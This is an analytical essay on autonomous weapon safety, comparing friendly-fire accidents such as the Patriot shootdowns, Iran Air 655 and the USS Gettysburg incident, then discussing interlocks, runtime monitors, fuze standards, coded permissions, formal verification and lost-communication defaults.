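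Patriot units mistakenly engaged two of 41,000 flights, or about 0.005%, but those two mistakes made up 18% of the 11 engagements by US batteries. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the Patriots had engaged them all, two mistakes would have been about 0.2% of engagements. The Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic protocol but found it poorly suited to this war.

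An engineer at the Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the logic for the automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard had little need to distinguish friendly aircraft from missiles, but the Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace. When the Army first fielded the Patriot, it advised against using automatic mode. The guidance changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which the mode seemed to work against Iraqi Scud missiles.

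Operational tests before 2003 had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, according to Hawley's 2007 report, but developers didn't fully fix the problem and operator training didn't include warnings about it. The Army's inquiry criticised "rote drills" and called the system too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Hawley had predicted trouble in an unpublished 1992 paper and so may be inclined to see the accidents as vindication, but the inquiry's criticism is consistent with Hawley's account.

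Scharre treats the shootdowns as "normal accidents", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In a complex system whose parts affect each other quickly, small failures will eventually combine in ways nobody foresaw. *Machine Failing* (2024) instead traces the Patriot cases and others to flaws in how armed forces acquire systems and develop their software. Armed forces can correct such flaws before a war, but if accidents are inevitable, the priority is to limit the damage from each one.

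For the Tornado, the second explanation seems stronger, because the inquiry found ordinary, correctable faults such as loose criteria and missing codes. The F/A-18 case is closer to Perrow's idea. Commanders added standby as a safeguard, but its combination with automatic mode made a harmless-sounding order lethal. Still, rehearsing the new procedure might have exposed the problem.

### Two cruisers and two wrong decisions

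On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a system that links radar, tracking and weapons, but the captain, Will Rogers, made the decision to fire. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

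The Vincennes crew misread correct data from Aegis, whereas the crew in the Tornado case accepted a wrong label from the computer. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that the airliner was climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the crew concluded that it was descending towards the ship at the speed of a fighter. Rogers ordered the crew to fire two missiles, which destroyed the airliner nine miles from the ship, little more than a minute's flight away.

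The crew tried an independent check. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor looked for the flight in the published schedule and reported finding none. The room was dark, the schedule involved a change of time zone, and the flight was late. Rogers, who was already fighting a surface battle, then received a report that an Iranian F-14 fighter had taken off. At about the same time, one of the ship's guns jammed, and the ship turned sharply to bring another to bear, sending loose objects flying around the control room.

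"Human error" only partly describes the Vincennes accident. The defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, announced changes to the displays that showed approaching targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. A display can show the right altitude and still make it hard for a busy person to see whether the number is going up or down. *Machine Failing* includes the Vincennes among its cases of flawed development.

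In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Hours earlier, the Houthi movement in Yemen had attacked the ships with drones and cruise missiles, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook the jets for more drones or missiles. The first missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected. About a minute later, the second missed another jet by one or two plane lengths.

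The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation of the incident, released in December 2025. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had failed repeatedly during the deployment, and those on duty didn't know it wasn't working. The data link that shared aircraft positions was also unreliable. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. Its crew ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire. Even so, the investigators judged that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given the information available.

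The Navy's summary, published by U.S. Fleet Forces Command, attributes the misidentification to a lack of joint training, weak backup among the crew and poor cohesion in the carrier group. It does not mention the equipment, but officials told reporters that the identification friend or foe (IFF) problem affected other ships too, and that the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, reports that the investigation found the incident entirely avoidable.

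Scharre argues that people who can see and stop a weapon keep one error from becoming many, and the Patriot crews did stop after each shootdown. The Gettysburg is a partial counterexample. Its crew made the same mistake twice in about a minute, and a person can prevent a repetition only after learning that the first shot was wrong.

### Guns that fired where friendly forces were

Published accounts of the next three accidents are briefer, and the exact sequence of events is less certain.

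On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired missiles towards a group of allied ships. The battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses a missile's radar. The frigate USS Jarrett, two or three miles away, had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. The gun reportedly locked on to the chaff and fired a burst, and four rounds hit the Missouri without seriously hurting anyone. The system had misclassified the chaff, but the rounds would have fallen harmlessly into the sea if nothing had been behind it. The firing arc, which limits the directions in which a gun may fire, failed to protect the Missouri. An arc that protects the gun's own ship is fairly easy to set because the ship's structure stays in place relative to the gun, but protecting a neighbouring ship requires the blocked directions to change as both ships move.

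In June 1996, a US Navy A-6 aircraft was towing a target for the Phalanx gun of the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri during an exercise in the Pacific. The gun hit the aircraft instead, but both crew members ejected safely. The inquiry reportedly found that an officer had ordered firing before the A-6 was out of the gun's range. The officer had no reason to doubt the intended target, but was mistaken to release the gun while the aircraft was in its field of fire and also resembled a target.

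In the South African accident, on 12 October 2007, a 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun went out of control during an exercise at Lohatlha. It fired along a line of neighbouring guns without any target having been chosen, killing nine soldiers and injuring more than a dozen. Early news stories suggested a computer fault and described the weapon as a robot, but according to the government's later account, the military's inquiry blamed a small broken pin in the mechanism that turned the gun. If so, a physical stop that kept the barrels from swinging towards people might have helped, while a more accurate target profile or a more careful approver would have made no difference.

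### Two uncertain cases from 2026

On 2 March 2026, during the US war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the loss to Kuwaiti air defences, which suggests a ground battery like the Patriot, but it doesn't identify the weapon. Unnamed sources told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that US Congressional Research Service data still listed the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses in September. Friendly fire is therefore well established, but it is unclear whether an automated weapon was involved. If a pilot chose the targets, the case doesn't belong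 in this comparison.

An American F-16 was lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. CENTCOM has preliminarily attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (CBS News, *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). This finding does not establish what part, if any, software played.

Early official statements about an accident may be wrong. Soon after the Vincennes shootdown, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the airliner was diving and outside its air corridor. Fogarty's inquiry found that it was climbing and inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

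### The causes compared

The table leaves out the two uncertain cases.

| Case | Wrong classification | Confusion over mode | Equipment fault | Area or firing arc not enforced | Human approval given in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Yes, by the computer | No | Yes, transponder | Partly, the route ignored the batteries' reach | Yes |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Yes, or a false track | Yes | Radar interference | Not reported | No, the order was only to prepare |
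| Flight 655, 1988 | Yes, by the crew | No | None central | No | Yes |
| Missouri, 1991 | Yes, chaff | Not reported | Not reported | Yes | No, automatic mode |
| A-6, 1996 | Yes, the towing aircraft | Not reported | Not reported | Yes | Yes, too early |
| Lohatlha, 2007 | No | Not reported | Yes, broken pin | Yes | No |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Yes | Not reported | Yes, IFF and data link | No | Yes |

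Wrong classification is the most common cause, appearing in six of the seven cases, but it never led to a strike without some other failure. In three cases a person approved a strike on a specific aircraft that they had misidentified, so approval by itself does not always prevent unintended engagements. Approval may still prevent some accidents, but these cases would not include them, because there is no accident to investigate when an operator correctly refuses a target. An armed force would have to count those refusals to know how much approval helps.

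Seven accidents also can't show which mode is safer, because nobody has published how many hours each system spent in each mode or how many objects it tracked in that time. Even the Patriot's 18% is imprecise. The 11 engagements came from one month of one war, so they aren't a random sample, and even if they were, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 52%.

The selection also favours accidents that were likely to come to light. In six of the seven cases the weapon hit the shooter's own side or an ally, which gave a government a strong reason to investigate. The seventh killed 290 people on a scheduled flight, which no government could have kept quiet. If a loitering munition destroys a farmer's truck behind enemy lines, the wreckage is in enemy hands and the attacker may record a successful strike. A lack of documented accidents with such weapons would therefore be poor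 evidence that they are safe.

Some of the lessons probably still apply to land weapons, such as the danger of a target profile as broad as the one the Tornado matched. But the Patriot crew could at least query the aircraft, and a working transponder would have saved it. Civilian trucks don't carry military transponders, so a weapon that treats the lack of a reply as a sign of an enemy would count it against every one of them.

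## Interlocks and monitors that block unauthorised firing

An interlock is a device or piece of software that blocks firing until set conditions are met. The standby setting in Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown was an interlock, but its only condition was that someone make the launcher ready. A better interlock would also have required current permission to engage, and checked both conditions just before the shot.

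### The firing rule

Engineers often describe a machine by listing its states and what moves it from one to the next. Four states are enough to describe a simple autonomous weapon.

| State | What the weapon does | What moves it on |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Scans for contacts | A contact matches the target profile |
| Tracking | Follows the contact and predicts its position | An authorisation covers this target |
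| Authorised | Keeps tracking, with permission to engage | Every condition of the firing rule holds |
| Firing | Carries out one engagement | The engagement ends, the count rises by one and the weapon returns to searching |

If someone has approved targets in advance, the weapon can pass from tracking to authorised in a fraction of a second. If a person approves each target, the weapon waits in the tracking state until they do. In both cases the same rule guards the last move. The weapon may fire only if:

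- its authorisation is valid and has not expired;
- the target belongs to a permitted class;
- the target's position is inside the permitted area;
- the number of engagements so far is below the cap.

Meeting all four conditions permits a shot but doesn't require one, so an operator can still call it off. If any condition is false, or the weapon can't determine whether it is true, the weapon must not fire. For example, a weapon that has lost track of its position should behave as if it were outside the area. The weapon must also check the conditions immediately before each engagement, because a permission can expire or a vehicle can cross the boundary after the weapon has entered the authorised state.

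The U.S. Department of Defense directive's requirement to stop or request further input is a looser version of this rule. The directive's 2023 text explicitly applies the requirement to limits on time and area.

The rule would have prevented only some of the accidents described earlier. It would have stopped the shot at the F/A-18 if commanders had withdrawn permission to engage as well as putting the launchers on standby. A boundary that moved with the Missouri would have stopped the Jarrett's gun. But in the Tornado, Flight 655 and Gettysburg cases, a person approved a target that the crew or the computer had labelled as hostile, so even a perfect interlock would have allowed those shots.

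### What a separate component can check

If the program that recognises targets also enforces the firing rule, a single bug can defeat both. The usual remedy is a runtime monitor, which is a simple, separate component that checks a complex system while it operates and can stop it. The monitor should be small enough for engineers to examine completely, which limits the conditions it can check.

Time is the easiest limit for an interlock to check. A quartz clock needs no outside signal, and one that drifts by 20 parts per million is wrong by less than two seconds after a day. The designer only has to make sure the interlock treats permission as expired if the clock stops.

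A counter is nearly as simple, provided it sits at the firing circuit and registers actual trigger signals instead of relying on the targeting software's tally. It has to keep its count through a loss of power, or a restart would restore the weapon's full allowance of engagements. It should also add one before each shot, so that a power failure between the two leaves the weapon with one engagement too few rather than one too many. A counter can register missile launches reliably, but its count doesn't show whether a burst from a gun was aimed at one vehicle or two.

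A counter in one weapon doesn't record the other weapons' engagements, so it can't show when the whole operation has reached its cap. Commanders can avoid this problem by dividing the cap among the weapons before launch. If the operation may make 20 engagements and uses 10 weapons, each gets two, and the total can't exceed 20 even if the weapons never communicate. But a weapon that finds no targets can't pass its share to one that finds five.

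Position is harder to check because the boundary applies to the target, and the weapon works out the target's position from its own position and the measured distance and direction to the target. If the typical error is 20 metres for the weapon's position and 15 metres for the measurement to the target, and the errors are independent, the combined error is √(20² + 15²) = 25 metres. A cautious designer might require the target to appear at least three times that distance, or 75 metres, inside the boundary. This margin removes about 7% of the permitted area in a square four kilometres on each side, but about half in a square 500 metres on each side, so small areas require good navigation.

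That margin covers ordinary random errors, but not false satellite signals that shift the weapon's estimated position by several kilometres. A monitor can compare the satellite position with one calculated from the weapon's own measured movements, and block firing if the two differ by too much. A separate component can therefore check the weapon's position if it has navigation it can trust.

A monitor can check that an authorisation message came from equipment holding the right key and is still in force, but not whether the sender thought about the decision.

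Target class is the condition a simple monitor can't really check. The targeting software passes it a label, such as "tank", and the monitor can confirm that tanks are on the permitted list, but its only evidence that the object is a tank comes from the cameras and classifier that produced the label. A monitor can sometimes apply a crude test of its own, though no such test distinguishes a tank from a bus. For example, a monitor on a ship's gun could require a separate measurement showing that the object is approaching at more than 250 metres per second, which would exclude fishing boats and helicopters but not fast jets.

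### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is a standard engineering pattern for guarding a complex program with a simple one. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that determines which controller is in charge. The architecture's original uses included trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems.

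Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the underlying idea with two programs that sort a list. One is fast but too complicated to verify, while the other is slow and proven correct. The fast program runs first and may rearrange items but not add, delete or change them. A simple check then tests whether the result is sorted. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

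Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight-control software is sophisticated and specific to that aircraft, but a second controller uses methods developed for the Boeing 747, which engineers had relied on for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the second one can handle.

The pattern is in one way easier to apply to a weapon's trigger than to an aircraft, because the safe action for a trigger is usually to do nothing, whereas an aircraft's safe controller has to be able to fly. Deciding what the rest of a loitering munition should do in the meantime is harder, particularly without communications. The default also has to be stricter for a weapon. Sha's monitor rejects only commands that might make the aircraft unstable, but a firing monitor should refuse every shot unless it can confirm that all the conditions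 hold.

The sorting example also shows why target class is so difficult to check. Checking that a list is in order is much simpler than sorting it quickly, but checking that an object is a tank is about as hard as recognising one. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) tries to apply the pattern to perception. Extra copies of a component share its design faults, which are frequent in systems that learn from data, so the paper favours combining different algorithms or kinds of sensor. Requiring both a radar and a thermal camera to recognise a target should reject some lookalikes. But the second recogniser is also complex and fallible, so its agreement adds evidence without proving that the target was identified correctly.

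Sha lists three things that engineers must verify for the arrangement to work: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, the simple part runs in time, and it still works correctly despite all the faults the designers have allowed for. In a weapon, this means that the targeting software should have no way to alter the monitor's clock, counter or list of permitted targets, and no route to the firing circuit that bypasses the monitor. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this kind of enforcement as a complement to checks made before use, because realistic systems that include machine learning still cannot be fully verified.

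### Lessons from fuzes

Armed forces have long used interlocks in fuzes, the devices that set off a warhead. In *Proving Fuze Safety*, a presentation from the US Army's fuze division, Redington (2024) says that fuzes up to the First World War mostly had a single safety mechanism and that their warheads were prone to going off accidentally. Fuzes of the Second World War began to require two independent physical conditions before arming. The modern US rules are in a military standard, MIL-STD-1316, which has been revised several times.

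Revision E of the standard requires at least two independent safety features, each of which must on its own prevent unintentional arming. The features must respond to different physical environments, and at least one of those environments must normally occur only after launch has begun. An artillery fuze might require both the acceleration of firing and the rapid spin of a shell. Dropping a crate of shells may produce a sharp jolt, but not the spin. It must also be impossible to arm an assembled fuze by hand.

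*MIL-STD-1316E* also sets maximum failure rates, and Redington lists the same figures for revision F, issued in 2017.

| Phase | Fuze arms when it should not | Fuze functions when it should not |
|---|---|---|
| Before the intended arming sequence starts | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before the munition leaves the launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| From then until it is a safe distance away | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

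These rates are mainly calculated. The standard requires verification by test only "to the extent practical", because confirming a rate of one in a million would mean firing several million fuzes. Analysts build a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of individual parts could combine to cause an accident, and estimate the probability that each part will fail.

In Redington's approach, analysts may assume that a software-controlled trigger fails 100% of the time, then check whether the remaining safeguards still meet the safety target. For an autonomous weapon, that would mean assuming that the targeting software will eventually command a forbidden shot, and requiring the interlocks to be good enough to block it.

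The standard also supports keeping sensing and firing apart. *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012), a presentation by the head of the Army's fuze management office, describes the changes planned for revision F. Designers would have to isolate the control of safety features from other processes in the munition. Any parts they couldn't isolate, including software, would also have to meet the fuze standard. A large image classifier would have great difficulty meeting it, so designers have a strong incentive to keep the classifier separate from the safety controls.

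A fuze's ability to fire can also expire. *MIL-STD-1316E* requires an electrically fired fuze to drain its firing energy within 30 minutes after its arming life ends or after it fails. Janow's planned revision replaced the 30 minutes with a period as short as practical. Draining the energy is a stronger safeguard than changing a setting, because a later software fault can't fire a circuit that has no energy left.

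Fuze safety is a limited precedent because its features protect the people who handle and launch the munition, and only until it is far enough away. Acceleration and spin can show that a shell has left the gun, but not whether it is heading for a tank or a school. The figure of one in a million therefore does not measure how often a weapon will strike the wrong object.

### Two interlocks and their shared causes

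Adding a second interlock makes a forbidden shot much less likely, provided that the two fail independently. If each fails to block one in every 1,000 forbidden shots that the targeting software attempts, both will fail on about one attempt in a million.

Now suppose that 5% of each interlock's failures come from a cause that disables both. If p is the failure rate of each interlock and β is the shared fraction, then approximately:

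chance that both fail = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

With the figures above, this is 0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² = 0.00005 + 0.0000009, or about 0.000051. The two interlocks therefore fail together about once in 19,600 attempts, 51 times the rate calculated by simple multiplication. Shared causes account for about 98% of these double failures.

| Arrangement | Every interlock fails about once in |
|---|---|
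| One interlock | 1,000 attempts |
| Two, fully independent | 1,000,000 |
| Two, with 5% shared causes | 19,600 |
| Three, with 5% shared causes that disable all three | 20,000 |
| Two, with 1% shared causes | 91,000 |

Adding a third interlock hardly improves reliability, while reducing the proportion of each interlock's failures that come from shared causes from 5% to 1% makes a double failure less than a quarter as likely. Even if that proportion is only 0.1%, shared causes produce about half of the double failures. A manufacturer who quotes a one-in-a-million chance of double failure for such a pair is therefore assuming that the interlocks share almost no causes of failure.

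Some shared causes are physical. Janow's example is heat, which can make two components fail at once, possibly in different ways. A shared power supply is another such cause. If a weapon takes both its time and its position from satellite signals, one false signal could defeat both conditions. In the M85 submunition, a jammed slide disabled both the impact fuze and the self-destruct device. Maintenance can also be a shared cause. Redington mentions a case in which certified components failed because someone had marked them with the word "pass". If the same inspector had marked both interlocks, both might have failed.

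Interlocks also block some shots they should allow, and these errors add up. If each interlock wrongly blocks one valid shot in 1,000, three together block about three in 1,000. That hardly matters for a weapon used against parked vehicles, but it may matter for a ship defending itself against a missile that is seconds away.

These figures cover only forbidden shots that the interlocks can recognise. If the classifier labels a bus as a tank, and the bus is inside the permitted area during the permitted period, the weapon will fire even if both interlocks work perfectly. A classifier that mistakes 1% of lookalikes for targets would usually cause far more wrong engagements than interlock failures would.

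### Coded permissions and nuclear locks

An interlock that checks for authorisation must distinguish a real permission from a forged or outdated one. Usually, the sender's equipment uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the message, and the weapon's monitor checks that the code matches the message. Someone who changes the expiry time or writes a new message without the key will almost certainly produce a mismatch.

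The authorisation message should identify the weapon, the target or class of targets, the area, the expiry time and the number of engagements. Otherwise a genuine permission for one mission could work in another. The message also needs a number that the weapon will accept only once, because an enemy could record a valid message and transmit it again.

Nuclear weapons provide the best-known precedent for coded permission. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks called permissive action links for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces in Europe. The people guarding such a weapon couldn't arm it until a higher authority released the code. Later versions also limited the number of attempts. If a lock has a six-digit code and disables the weapon after five wrong guesses, a thief who guesses at random has at most a 5 in 1,000,000 chance of opening it.

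Such a lock works only if people handle the code properly. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that the US Air Force had for years set a code on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. The Air Force has denied this. Keys would be harder to protect for autonomous weapons than for nuclear weapons, because forces might issue permissions every day, to many weapons, from command posts that the enemy could capture. A short expiry time reduces the damage from a stolen permission, but someone who steals the key can issue new permissions until the key is cancelled.

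A nuclear lock controls who may release the weapon, but planners choose the target. Similarly, authenticating a permission to attack any tank in an area proves that the right equipment sent the permission, but the classifier still determines which objects are tanks.

### What a mathematical proof covers

Tests cover a sample of cases, while formal verification uses mathematics to prove claims about every case in a model. Model checking, a common method, determines whether a property holds in every state of a formal specification, as *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) explains.

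The firing rule suits this method well. The weapon has four states, and there are four yes-or-no facts to track: whether the authorisation is genuine, whether it has expired, whether the target's label is permitted, and whether the position is inside the area. The shot count, capped at two, can be zero, one or two. That gives 4 × 2⁴ × 3 = 192 combinations, and a computer can examine all of them and every move between them almost instantly. If the design allowed a restart to reset the counter, the checker would find the sequence in which the weapon fires twice, loses power and fires a third time.

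The same exhaustive approach won't work on what the camera sees. A black-and-white image of one million pixels, each with 256 possible shades, has so many possible versions that their number would be about 2.4 million digits long. Cleverer methods don't have to list every image, but they still need an exact definition of which images show a tank. Engineers can prove that a weapon never fires at anything labelled as a bus, but this doesn't rule out its firing at a bus that has been mislabelled.

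A published aviation example has a similar limit. Webster and colleagues used model checking to compare a program controlling a pilotless aircraft with Britain's Rules of the Air, which human pilots must follow. According to *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023), the rules run to some 15,000 words, and translating all of them into formal logic would have been impractical. The method also checked an abstract model of the aircraft. A correct proof of this kind can still miss a rule that nobody formalised or a fault in a part that the model left out.

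#### The helicopter that survived a cyberattack

*Formally verified* software has also flown on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a military helicopter that can fly itself. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, protected the helicopter against hacking. In 2013 professional attackers broke into the original version and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere they liked.

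The engineers rebuilt the helicopter's mission computer around seL4, a small program that controls what memory other programs may use and what channels they may use to communicate with each other. Researchers had proved mathematically that seL4's roughly 10,000 lines of code behave as specified, and that a program running on it can't alter data it has no permission to alter. The engineers then put the camera software in an isolated compartment.

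The article explains the design using a smaller drone built to resemble the helicopter. On this drone, a single trusted component checks commands from the ground station and passes only authenticated ones to the flight computer. An equivalent design for a weapon would put the monitor between the targeting software and the trigger.

In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot aboard while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked it. The attack compromised some subsystems but didn't affect the safety of the flight, and the pilot never touched the controls. The attackers had the code and the documentation, and the engineers had deliberately given them full control of the camera's compartment.

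This is strong evidence that isolation can work outside a laboratory, though it rests on assumptions. The analysis of the smaller drone assumed that its cryptography was sound and left out radio jamming. The proofs were linked only informally to the security of the whole vehicle. *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019) lists further gaps in the seL4 proof at that time. Researchers had not yet verified how seL4 starts up or ruled out information leaks through the timing of operations.

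Even with perfect isolation, an attacker who controlled the helicopter's camera could send false data to the mission software. That software validated the data it received, but a weapon's monitor would have no simple way to tell that a picture of a tank was false. Isolation can stop a compromised camera from firing the weapon directly, but false images could still mislead the person or system authorised to fire it.

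### Arkin's ethical governor

The most ambitious early proposal was to build the law into the interlock. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) presented a design and a prototype of a component, the governor, that restricts a robot's use of lethal force to what the laws of war and the rules of engagement permit. When the robot's planning software proposes a lethal action, the governor checks it against a set of constraints. If the action breaks any of them, the governor blocks it, notifies the planning software, which can look for another plan, and warns the operator of the possible violation.

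This design has the right default, and its parts are arranged much like those of the firing rule, but the conditions differ. A clock and a counter can test limits on time and number, but Arkin and colleagues also wanted the governor to ensure that a lethal response was ethically permissible, which depends on what the target is and who is nearby.

Sharkey, in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, objects that a computer can only carry out a fully specified procedure, and that there is no adequate definition of a civilian that a programmer could translate into code. Machine learning weakens the first half of this objection, since a classifier can learn from examples without a written definition. But the examples still need correct labels, and the ICRC's case of the stolen weapons shows that whether someone is a lawful target may depend on motives that an image cannot capture.

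Arkin has argued that robots may eventually distinguish targets better than soldiers do in the confusion of battle. Better information would improve a governor's decisions, but that would not make the governor an independent check on the robot's perception.

*Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011) makes a different criticism, that the metaphor of an ethical "governor" hides a conflict of interest. The word recalls the device that keeps an engine from running too fast. An engine's owner wants that device to work, because a runaway engine would wreck the owner's property. But the designer or operator of a military robot may have an interest in a strike that an ethical governor would block. This criticism applies to every interlock that its user controls.

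That seems right, and it is a reason to keep control of the settings away from the unit that uses the weapon. If only a higher headquarters holds the key that can widen the limits, an operator under pressure for more strikes can't quietly relax them. This offers no protection if the headquarters wants the limits gone. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that a report would go to military lawyers for review, which might discourage soldiers from illegal engagements. He also said he didn't know whether the Pentagon intended to use the design.

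### Legal limits on a chip

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much broader system for controlling AI agents of all kinds, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). The owner would register each AI system under an identified person or organisation and attach legal documents that pair ordinary text with rules a computer can execute. A "legal interlock" would check each act against those rules before it happens, and could allow it, deny it or refer it to a responsible person.

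The documents for a weapon would include the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan. Before launch, the limits on area, period and target classes would be loaded onto dedicated hardware in the weapon, which could block an engagement even without a communications link. For some kinds of engagement, a commander and a legal officer would each have to approve the engagement through separately managed interlocks, so that one compromised component couldn't authorise force alone. A component that learned from past decisions could narrow the weapon's authority but never widen it, much as lower commanders may only add restrictions to the rules of engagement.

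AULA improves on the ethical governor in some respects. It ties each permission to a named officer, and it enforces limits with a separate chip, which makes them harder for faulty targeting software to override. Because layers of safeguards multiply their protection only when they fail independently, Blycha and colleagues spread the layers across different mechanisms and organisations. They also leave the judgements of distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer.

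The proposal is still largely untested. Its worked military example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and a paper on lethal weapons is still to come. Blycha and colleagues say the design needs a formal specification and an explicit account of the attacks it should withstand. They also say that simulations comparing it with existing controls have not yet produced quantitative results. They concede that badly drafted rules could do more harm than good, and that the system can record a careless approval but can't prevent one.

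A more basic difficulty is that much of AULA's protection comes from the other party to a transaction. A bank, for example, could refuse to deal with an AI agent whose permission had expired, even if the agent's own interlock had failed, but a weapon's target can't refuse a strike. Blycha and colleagues list acts without a participating counterparty among the remaining risks of their design, and a missile launch is a clear example. Protection would have to come from the weapon's own chip and the people who approve its missions. The chip, like any other simple monitor, would still depend on a label from the targeting software.

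Other governments would also have trouble confirming that such controls exist. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of researchers that campaigns for limits on military robots, considers it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option. ICRAC's *Working Paper #2* (2018) therefore suggests tamper-proof records of each engagement, which a treaty organisation could request afterwards to confirm that a person directly controlled the attack. AULA's log of permissions and verdicts could serve a similar purpose. Inspectors would need a way to detect missing entries, such as comparing the number of recorded engagements with the ammunition the force used.

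## What the weapon does when communication is lost

An interlock inside a weapon can keep checking the time, the area and the number of engagements after the radio link fails, but the people who set those limits can no longer intervene. The weapon may still detect an object, match it to its target profile and strike it, while the operator can neither approve nor stop the strike and may not learn of it until much later.

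Jamming is the best-known cause of a lost link, but distance and terrain also break links. A small drone diving at a vehicle may drop behind a row of trees, so the operator's picture can break up in the last seconds before impact, when it would be most useful.

What a weapon does when it loses communication depends on the kind of permission it has. If an operator has to approve each target, a weapon still waiting for approval doesn't fire. Under a veto system, it fires when the countdown ends, unless the designer has made the countdown stop when the link is lost. A weapon with advance permission carries on as before, but nobody can call it off if a ceasefire begins. In each case, someone has to decide before launch what the weapon will do if it loses contact.

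### Five possible defaults

| Default | Military cost | Risk for civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Abort the attack and disarm | The force loses the attack and usually the weapon, and the enemy can stop attacks by jamming | Low, mainly from falling wreckage and duds |
| Return to base | The weapon needs fuel for the way back and may lead the enemy to the launch site | Low, though an armed weapon may crash on the way |
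| Wait and try to reconnect | The target may escape, and air defences have longer to shoot the weapon down | Low while it waits, but any earlier approval becomes outdated |
| Continue only against a target already chosen | The weapon misses if the target hides, and it can't switch to a better one | Moderate, because nobody can call it off if the scene changes or it confuses two objects |
| Search for new targets | Some weapons hit decoys or friendly forces, and nobody can recall them | High, because every lookalike in the area is at risk |

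A weapon that waits will eventually run out of fuel, so it also needs one of the other defaults for when it stops waiting. Designers can combine the defaults in other ways too. For example, a drone might continue if its pilot had already chosen a target and return if not.

If a drone follows its pilot's orders until the link fails and then searches for new targets by itself, the enemy can trigger that switch by jamming the link. The commander no longer decides when human control ends, and the drone may start its search over a village instead of a trench.

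### The US clause on lost communications

The U.S. Department of Defense once had an explicit rule for lost communications, in the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09. It covered semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles, ships and aircraft. Designers had to ensure that "in the event of degraded or lost communications" such a weapon would not select and engage targets that had "not been previously selected by an authorized human operator". The clause therefore permitted every default in the table except the last, so a drone could continue its attack on a tank its pilot had selected but could not select a new target.

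The clause set a condition for using the ordinary approval process but did not ban weapons that search when jammed. A military service that wanted such a weapon could still seek permission from three senior officials. The clause also covered "specific target groups" without defining them, so a developer might have argued that every tank of one model was a group the operator had selected. The 2023 definition rules out that argument.

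But the 2023 version of the U.S. Department of Defense's policy leaves out the lost-communications clause. Under the new wording, a semi-autonomous weapon avoids senior review only if it is "without any modes of operation" in which it is meant to be autonomous. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 text, describes this in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* as clarifying that any weapon with an autonomous mode needs review. A drone designed to choose its own targets after losing its link has such a mode, so it would still need senior review.

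The change matters more for unintended behaviour, because the 2012 clause required a particular result when communications failed, whereas the new wording concerns the modes that designers intend. More general duties fill part of the gap. Both versions list jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and the current one requires a weapon that can't stay within the operator's intended time and area to end the engagement or get further input. Without a link it can't get input, so it must end the engagement. However, that duty doesn't stop the weapon from engaging a new target it finds within that time and area.

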